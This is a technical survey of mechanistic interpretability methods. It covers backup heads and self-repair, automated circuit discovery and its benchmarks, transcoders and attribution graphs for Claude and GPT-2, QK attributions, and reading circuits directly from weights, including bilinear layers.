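Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%, and other heads that had contributed little before were now copying the name. Later researchers called this *self-repair*, or the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but did not test this.

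Because of self-repair, single ablations can mislead about both groups of heads. The name movers look unimportant because the backups compensate for their loss, and a backup can look unimportant because it does little until the name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. It also proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head to any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model.

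Their solution is to ablate each head twice, first with the name movers present and then with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows between the two. They measured how often a true backup ranked above another head, where chance is 50%. Single ablation scored 60%, the best of the other intact-model methods scored 67%, and the new ranking scored 94%. Removing other sets of three heads, with similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. However, researchers must already know the primary heads to use the method.

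*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by patching many different sets of heads while holding some of the later heads at their original values, so that those later heads can't compensate. Under ordinary patching, the backup heads had a larger effect than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14), which would suggest that the backups are mainly responsible for the behaviour. With compensation blocked, the name movers had the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60).

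### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each path-patching experiment by hand. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the process with an algorithm called ACDC, presented in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC works backwards from the output towards the input. It patches one edge at a time and permanently deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand.

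The drawback was the amount of computation required. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the earlier head in each pair can affect the later head's queries, keys or values, so there are 28,512 possible edges between heads alone. Testing each edge on 200 prompts takes 5.7 million runs of the model, and larger models have far more edges.

*Attribution patching* replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. If a is an activation and L is the score, then

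change in L ≈ (a on contrasting prompt − a on original prompt) · (gradient of L with respect to a)

The gradient measures how much the score would change per small change in each component of a. A single backward pass, the same operation used in training, computes the gradient for every activation in the model. To score an edge, one multiplies the change in the earlier node's output by the gradient at the later node's input. Scoring all 28,512 edges takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used this method to develop *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which scores every edge and keeps the top k.

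The formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, and its estimate can be far off when that isn't true. Suppose the score equals the activation a up to a = 1 and stays at 1 for larger a. If a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt, patching would lower the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Attribution patching also can't use the KL divergence between the patched and original outputs, one of the metrics that Conmy and colleagues recommended. This divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is always zero.

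*Integrated gradients* fix the example by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. At a = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the gradients are 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/3. Multiplying by the change in a, −3, gives the correct answer, −1. The amount of computation grows with the number of points but not with the number of edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this to EAP and called the result EAP-IG. They also showed that a circuit can resemble one that researchers found by hand and still be unfaithful. The smallest plain EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. They suspected that a plain EAP circuit did poorly on a different task because it lacked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP layer.

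### Ranking the methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, provides a common way to compare these methods. Its circuit track covers name completion, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks a model's components or edges, and the benchmark evaluates circuits of increasing size, starting at 0.1% of the graph. Faithfulness is rescaled so that 0 means no better than an empty circuit and 1 means equal to the full model. Two scores summarise the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. CPR is the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better).

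*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition on this benchmark. EAP-IG beat plain EAP on CPR in all eleven model-task combinations, often by a wide margin. On CMD the two were close, and plain EAP was slightly ahead in three cases. Averaging the scores of several methods improved CPR further on name completion, from 1.85 to 2.43 for GPT-2 small. Another entry improved its results by discarding edges whose EAP-IG scores changed sign across samples of the data.

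A method called MAttr has since taken first place on the official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes how it learns a ranking of components by gradient descent instead of calculating one from a formula. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, partly replaces the activations of components ranked too low to be included, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the correct answer.

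The full model scores 1 on CPR, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the model does, perhaps because they leave out components that work against it, such as the negative name movers. MAttr's developers acknowledge that CPR rewards this and gives most of its weight to very large circuits. A high CPR shows that a method is good at finding components that help with a task, but not that the circuit reproduces the model's computation. On CMD, which penalises overshooting, MAttr does much worse than JuntaLearner, the method introduced in *Slaying the Hydra*.

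Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with the older methods on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. As well as faithfulness, they measured how much performance the model loses without the circuit ("kill"), and how much of this loss is specific to the task ("net"), which they calculated by subtracting the average damage to other tasks. They gave small circuits more weight and no credit for overshooting. The table shows average scores, with the better-scoring version of each older method:

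| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, default settings | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

This ranking is quite different from MIB's, with EAP-IG below plain EAP and MAttr strong only on faithfulness. This is partly because each learned method does best on what it was trained to do. MAttr is trained by patching everything outside the circuit, and JuntaLearner by patching the circuit itself. The comparison also covers only attention heads, and JuntaLearner's developers designed two of its three measures. Perhaps the most striking result is that ordinary patching still does well even though it misses backup heads. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage over it is speed on the largest model, where the slowest task took JuntaLearner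 about 15 minutes and patching every head took 97.

### Where, but not what

These methods identify important heads, layers and edges but don't explain what they do. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls this the major downside of automated search. Wang and colleagues had to work out the role of each class of heads from attention patterns and further experiments.

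A head may also have more than one role. The induction heads in the indirect-object circuit normally help to continue a repeated sequence, but here they signal the position of a repeated name. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG tended to rank the same heads highest from task to task, and removing them often damaged other tasks more than the one under study. Such heads are important, but finding them in a circuit reveals little about how the model does that particular task.

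MLP layers are a harder case because the graph treats all 3,072 neurons in each GPT-2 small layer as a single node. Wang and colleagues left these layers in place throughout and did not try to explain them. Removing any one MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. The MLP layers evidently compute something the circuit needs, but a graph that treats each layer as one node can't show what.

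## Transcoders and attribution graphs

Using SAE features as nodes is not enough to show what an MLP layer computes, because features before the layer affect features after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons. Researchers therefore train a *transcoder*, a more readable substitute for the layer, and trace the computation through it. This produces an *attribution graph*, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output for one prompt.

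### Imitating an MLP layer

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) looks for connections between features that hold for more than one input. In its example, a feature for Polish surnames activates a second feature on the other side of an MLP layer. Patching can show that this happens in one text, but not whether it happens in every text or whether an English surname would have had the same effect. If both features come from SAEs, the strength of the connection depends on the state of all the neurons in between, which changes with the input.

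A transcoder takes the same input x as the MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activation of one feature. Like a neuron, a feature has a read vector (its row of W_enc) and a write vector (its column of W_dec). The b terms are learned constants. A transcoder is therefore an MLP layer itself, but with many more units, few of which are active on any one token. Training minimises

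‖MLP output − predicted output‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

where λ determines how much accuracy to give up for sparser activations.

An SAE can have the same two equations and penalty as a transcoder, but the first term of its loss compares its output with its input instead of with the MLP layer's output.

Once transcoders replace the MLP layers, the direct effect of one feature on another at the same token is the first feature's activation times the virtual weight between them, just as for two neurons. Because these weights don't depend on the input, researchers can learn something about a feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues took one feature from the first layer of GPT-2 small and multiplied its read vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that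 the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

Transcoder features are about as readable as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, researchers judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The difference is too small to favour either method. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features.

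### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Each of these transcoders imitates a single layer, so researchers call them *per-layer transcoders*. They produce long graphs because models often strengthen the same piece of information in one layer after another, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for every repetition. One likely reason for the repetition is that the residual stream's vector tends to grow from layer to layer, so information written early counts for less unless later layers repeat it.

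Ameisen and colleagues avoided this with a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

predicted MLP output at layer m = sum over layers l ≤ m of W_dec(l→m) z(l)

Here z(l) contains the activations of the features that read at layer l, and W_dec(l→m) contains the vectors that they write to layer m. The features use JumpReLU, a nonlinearity that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Training covers all layers together and adds up their squared errors. The sparsity penalty is

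λ × sum over features of tanh(c × length of the feature's write vectors, joined end to end × its activation)

where c is a constant and tanh is a function that levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strongly active costs little more if it becomes stronger.

Using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead of per-layer transcoders can change the graphs substantially. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replaced them. In a pair of graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

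The drawback of CLTs is their size. For a model with L layers, a CLT has roughly L/2 times as many decoder weights as a set of per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs still did as well or better with the same training compute. In a joint 2025 report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several other groups also reported results favouring CLTs on GPT-2, even after controlling for the number of parameters. But per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse, and they are easier to train.

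### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately, but its features tend to be narrower. In *feature splitting*, many specific features appear where one might expect a single general one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a true "say 'during'" feature, which would be active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and the larger the CLT, the less general its features seemed to be.

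Splitting can also leave gaps in the general features that remain. In *feature absorption*, a general feature stops responding to some of its cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead. The general feature might then represent "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

Narrow features make a mechanism hard to follow across prompts, even though each may be interpretable, because different fragments of the same concept are active each time. A smaller dictionary has broader features but captures less of the computation. In practice, researchers group related features by hand.

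### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues first build a *replacement model* by substituting the CLT's predictions for every MLP layer. The attention heads still run as usual. Errors in one layer change the input to the next, so they can accumulate. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were moderately hard because they included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain the original's output on an arbitrary prompt.

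The researchers next remove the disagreement on the prompt under study. At each layer and token position, they calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction and add it back as a constant. Each correction appears in the graph as an *error node*, which can influence later nodes but has no inputs and no interpretation. The outputs now match exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss.

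The researchers then freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation scaling factors at their values on this prompt. The only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds, so everything between one feature's activation and the input to another feature's threshold is linear. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *local replacement model* because its constants are valid for only one prompt.

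The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output logits. A feature that is active at three token positions appears as three nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = activation of s × virtual weight(s→t)

The virtual weight here sums every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream and through attention heads, whose OV matrices are scaled by the frozen attention weights. It excludes routes through other features, which appear in the graph as separate edges. For a cross-layer feature, the sum also includes its write vectors for all the layers between s and t. A backward pass from t, with the nonlinearities frozen, gives all of t's incoming edges at once. Those edges add up exactly to the input of t's threshold, so the graph contains a complete account of why each feature was active, apart from whatever determined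 the attention patterns.

### Measuring influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes matter, the researchers need to measure indirect effects as well as direct ones. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other is

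B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the paths of one step, A² those of two steps, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edges.

As a toy example, suppose an output logit receives 6 from feature F and −2 from feature G. F receives 3 from a token embedding and 1 from an error node, while G receives 4 from the same token. After rescaling, F supplies 0.75 of the logit's input and G 0.25, and the token supplies 0.75 of F's input and all of G's. Then

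influence of the token = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.81

influence of the error node = 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19

Influence uses absolute values, so it measures the size of a node's effect regardless of direction. G therefore counts as influential even though it lowers the logit.

Two scores based on influence describe how much of a graph the features explain:

- The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens, without ending at an error node. In the toy graph it is 0.81.
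- The *completeness score* looks at each node's immediate inputs and measures what share comes from features or tokens, giving more weight to influential nodes. In the toy graph it is 0.91, since only one of F's two inputs is an error node and the other nodes have none.

Completeness is a more lenient metric than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. On a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, a CLT and per-layer transcoders with the same number of features had nearly equal completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for newer open-source CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95.

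Imitating the MLP layers more accurately doesn't always improve these scores. The joint report by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describes *skip transcoders*, which add a linear shortcut from the layer's input to its output. They had smaller reconstruction errors than ordinary transcoders, but generally lower replacement scores for GPT-2. In the same report, fine-tuning GPT-2 transcoders to match the original model's predictions made the predictions more similar but slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

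Pruning removes the nodes with the least influence on the output, and then the least important edges between the remaining nodes. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence and the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, though many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes. On one acronym prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70 (counting the removed nodes as errors), while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.87.

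### Grouping features and testing the graph

The researchers then group features with similar roles into *supernodes*. In one example, the model has to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers treat the three as a unit. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough. The final diagrams therefore depend on human judgement about which features belong together and which are worth showing.

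The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers test whether the original model works the same way by changing a supernode's activation in the original and comparing the effects with the graph. Adding a cross-layer feature's write vectors at each layer would count some of its effect twice, since what it writes to layer 3 may partly result from what it wrote to layer 2. They therefore calculate the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and recompute only the later layers.

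Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the logit of a token. With attention frozen, inhibiting A is almost certain to weaken B, because the graph's edge and the experiment use the same linear weights. The responses of C and the token's logit are the informative part of the test. The researchers also often have to set features to negative values to change the output, although switching them off should have been enough. They suspect this is because the supernodes capture only part of each mechanism.

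### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku using a CLT with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

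The graph contains evidence of both a two-step route from Dallas to Austin and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which excite features that raise the logit of "Austin". In parallel, features for the word "capital" excite features for saying the name of a capital, and these also promote "Austin". The shortcut contributes too, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

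The researchers tested the two-step route by inhibiting one supernode at a time:

| Inhibited supernode | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, "Texas" hardly changes | "say Austin" weakens |
| "say a capital" | | Words that are not capitals |

They then identified the California features on a matching prompt about Oakland. When they activated these features on the Dallas prompt and inhibited the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence for the intermediate step than inhibition alone, because damaging a model can produce many different wrong answers, but a shortcut from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. The replacement also worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed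 stronger activation.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) obtained the same result with Gemma-2 2B in *circuit-tracer*, a paper about open-source software for building these graphs. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. This reduced the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" then had a probability of 30%. Interventions this strong show that the features can control which state's capital the model gives, but they are weaker evidence of how much the model relies on those features at their normal strength.

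Lindsey and colleagues also used the method to study behaviours including arithmetic, refusals and rhyme planning. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even in these cases, they estimate that the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the failures have a clear cause. When a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refuses, the refusal can't be traced to its source because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. The CLT probably saw little text of this kind in training.

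In other cases, the behaviour depends on a feature being inactive, and the graph omits inactive features by default. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for well-known names. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers have to explain why the "can't answer" features stayed off. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". This approach works when they already suspect which contrast matters, but one attraction of attribution graphs is that they don't require a hypothesis in advance.

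### Why a head attends where it does

The most important gap in the original method is that its graphs can't explain attention patterns, because the method freezes them. When the model predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt" in the text about Aunt Sally, the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. It leaves out how the model matched the second "Aunt" with the first, which researchers had already explained in two-layer models. Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression. Similarly, when the model has to choose between three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

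Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with *QK attributions*. They start from the fact that the attention score, before softmax, is a product of the residual stream at two positions. If SAEs express both streams as sums of features, one can multiply out the product:

score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of a_i × b_j × (v_i · W_QK u_j) + terms for constants and SAE errors

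Here a_i and v_i are the activation and direction of feature i at the position that attends (the query side), and b_j and u_j are the activation and direction of feature j at the position that receives attention (the key side). W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by the size of their terms.

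They also need to know which heads to examine. The edges of a transcoder graph can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. They can then calculate each head's share of an edge, which they call its *head loading*:

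head loading = a_s × a_t × (v_t · W_O W_V v_s) × attention weight

where s is the source feature and t the target. This solution gives up the main advantage of transcoders. SAEs don't bridge the MLP layers' nonlinearities, so effects that pass through those layers are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt at hand.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to it partly as a name and partly as the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of these heads' attention patterns. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as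 many.

For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B, which the earlier work had only hypothesised. Suppressing these features at option B and adding them at another option changed the model's answer. The attributions also showed that the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Explaining how the model recognises 1945 as the correct date would also require explaining how the "correct answer" features arise.

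QK attributions explain attention scores, but softmax makes the attention each token receives depend on the scores of all the tokens. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. The method calculates those negative contributions, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand. A feature's role in one prompt may also be a poor guide to what a head does in general. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying heads across many texts.

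Other researchers have looked for pairs of directions in a head's query and key spaces without listing every pair of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces with a clear meaning in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B and calculates how much each contributes to the attention score. But these methods are not yet standard. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention when they build their graphs, and they list this as a limitation.

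### The same output by another route

A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output, but its training doesn't require it to compute that output the same way. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function, which would give different results on unfamiliar inputs. They call agreement between the two mechanisms *mechanistic faithfulness*. Error nodes don't help here, because they correct the output on one prompt whether or not the mechanism is right.

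CLTs raise a more specific worry, which comes from the same property that makes their graphs short. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features exciting a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph omits these interactions, so it is wrong if the original model does work this way.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts in the CLT. Suppose one early feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Concatenated, these vectors have length √4 = 2. Four separate features with the same activation, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower for the single early feature (and tanh lowers it further), even if the original model computes the result in several steps.

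Two of Ameisen and colleagues' tests measure faithfulness across many features. In the first, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. In the second, they made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and compared their responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the responses diverged even more than their directions. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse, and per-layer transcoders had broadly similar results.

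The two tests give stronger support for edges that span a few layers than for long chains. This is a problem because the long chains make the graphs interesting. The case studies still had good results, perhaps because the researchers tested large groups of features and checked only whether an effect went in the expected direction. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

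Another way to test a method is to apply it where the mechanism is already known. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 how GPT-2 small completes such prompts. Certain MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

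Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, which reached 59% token accuracy with an average of 79 features active per token. Its graph led to features for larger numbers. The most influential one for the answer "18" responds to later years in passages full of dates, including a year in Roman numerals. But its effect on the output hardly depends on the starting year. It promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, so it would promote "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affects the output only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and promotes numbers from about 10 to 30.

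Many such features, each covering part of the range, could together produce the right behaviour. That would still differ from the neuron-based description, in which a single unit makes the comparison across many starting years. Goodfire takes the results as evidence that the CLT can find relevant structure, but also as a hint that it breaks the computation down differently. The comparison is not quite even, because Goodfire chose its features from a graph for one prompt, whereas Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined many prompts, which makes it easier to find units that work for every starting year.

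A similar disagreement arises over addition. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. The second path uses "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should have led the model to add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

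Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the representations of numbers directly and found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The graphs don't recover this structure. According to the joint report by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, transcoders can "shatter" such shapes because their training rewards preserving information but not geometry. A lookup table and a helix may describe the same computation, but only the helix suggests a rule that covers numbers in general.

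The report calls attribution graphs "execution traces" because they can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The virtual weights between transcoder features apply to every prompt, but even some of the largest weights connect features that never seem to be active together.

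## Reading connections directly from the weights

An attribution graph explains a model's behaviour on only one prompt. The weights are the natural place to look for a *global* description, one that covers every prompt as a program's source code covers every input, because they don't change from prompt to prompt. In small models without MLP layers, researchers have multiplied weight matrices together and read much of the model's behaviour from the result. MLP layers make this harder, as does superposition, which creates large connections that serve no purpose.

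### Tables of tokens

Elhage and colleagues started with transformers that have one layer of attention heads and no MLP layer. Leaving position aside, the heads in such a model read nothing but token embeddings, and what they write goes straight to the logits. Two matrix products therefore describe everything a head does:

QK table = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV table = W_U W_O W_V W_E

W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The QK and OV tables each have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK table is the attention score (before softmax) that one token gives another. An entry in the OV table is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another.

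The largest entries reveal three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call *skip-trigrams*, which consist of a token from earlier in the text, the current token, and the next token. If "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset". Other heads handle words that the model splits into tokens differently depending on whether they follow a space. "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but otherwise it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to the complete name and raise the logit of "alph".

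With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to a giant linear regression, whose algorithm is fully known but too large to keep in mind all at once. Single entries can also mislead. A head may have a weight of zero for a pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair.

An OV table can be summarised by its eigenvalues. If a table M has an eigenvector v with a positive eigenvalue λ, then Mv = λv, so attending to that mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture. Many positive eigenvalues therefore suggest that a head copies what it attends to, whereas a random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. The measure isn't conclusive, because the eigenvalues of a table add up to the sum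 of its diagonal and so describe copying only on average. For example, a table for two tokens with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

### Induction heads as a product of two heads

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads also read what the first layer's heads wrote. An earlier head can affect a later head's queries, its keys or its values, and Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. They measured the strength of K-composition from the weights alone:

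‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)

Here W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K comes from the later head, W_OV = W_O W_V comes from the earlier one, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The researchers then subtracted the value expected from random matrices.

In the two-layer model they studied, the strongest composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads are *induction heads*, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it, as in the text about Aunt Sally. The weights show how they find the right position. Another product gives a table for the two heads together:

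matching table = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E

Each entry is the score that the current token gives to a position because of the token before that position. If the diagonal entries are large, the head attends to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. An induction head therefore needs a matching table that gives identical tokens high scores and an OV table that copies. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this finding was circular, since they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition, but strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues.

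They also tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which is unlike normal text, and the heads still attended to the right positions. A global description should allow correct predictions like this one about inputs far from the training data. This prediction did not come from the weights alone, though, because the researchers also used attention patterns on ordinary text to work out what the heads were doing.

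A software bug initially hid some of the composition between heads. The corrected results still show the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The simplest version of the mechanism was therefore incomplete, even in a model this small.

*Beyond Components* (2025) extends this approach by splitting the matrices of both attention heads and MLP layers into separate directions. But an MLP layer has a nonlinearity between its two matrices, so one can't simply multiply them together.

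### Bilinear layers

A ReLU neuron outputs zero unless its total input is positive, so the effect of any one input depends on all the others. As Pearce, Dooms and colleagues explain in *Weight-based interpretability*, the only way to find out what a ReLU will output is to give it an input. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the same researchers avoid the problem by changing the architecture. A *bilinear layer* is a gated MLP layer without the nonlinearity. Each of its neurons has two read vectors, w and v, and multiplies their dot products with the input:

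activation = (w · x)(v · x) = sum over all pairs (i, j) of w_i v_j × x_i x_j

The input affects the output only through products of two of its components, and each product has a fixed weight. For any output direction, researchers can add up these weights across all neurons to get a symmetric *interaction matrix* Q. The layer's output in that direction is exactly

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

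where the e's are Q's eigenvectors and the λ's are its eigenvalues. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions explain most of the output.

Suppose x₁ is 1 when the text has just used a negation such as "not", x₂ is 1 when a negative word such as "bad" would otherwise come next, and a neuron computes x₁x₂. Its interaction matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5, which gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

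The neuron acts as a logical AND. When only one input is active, the two terms cancel. When both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar circuit in a six-layer bilinear model trained on children's stories. One output feature is active on negations and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest inputs are pairs of a negation feature and a feature that promotes negative words, and neither kind of feature has much effect on its own. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors alone predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

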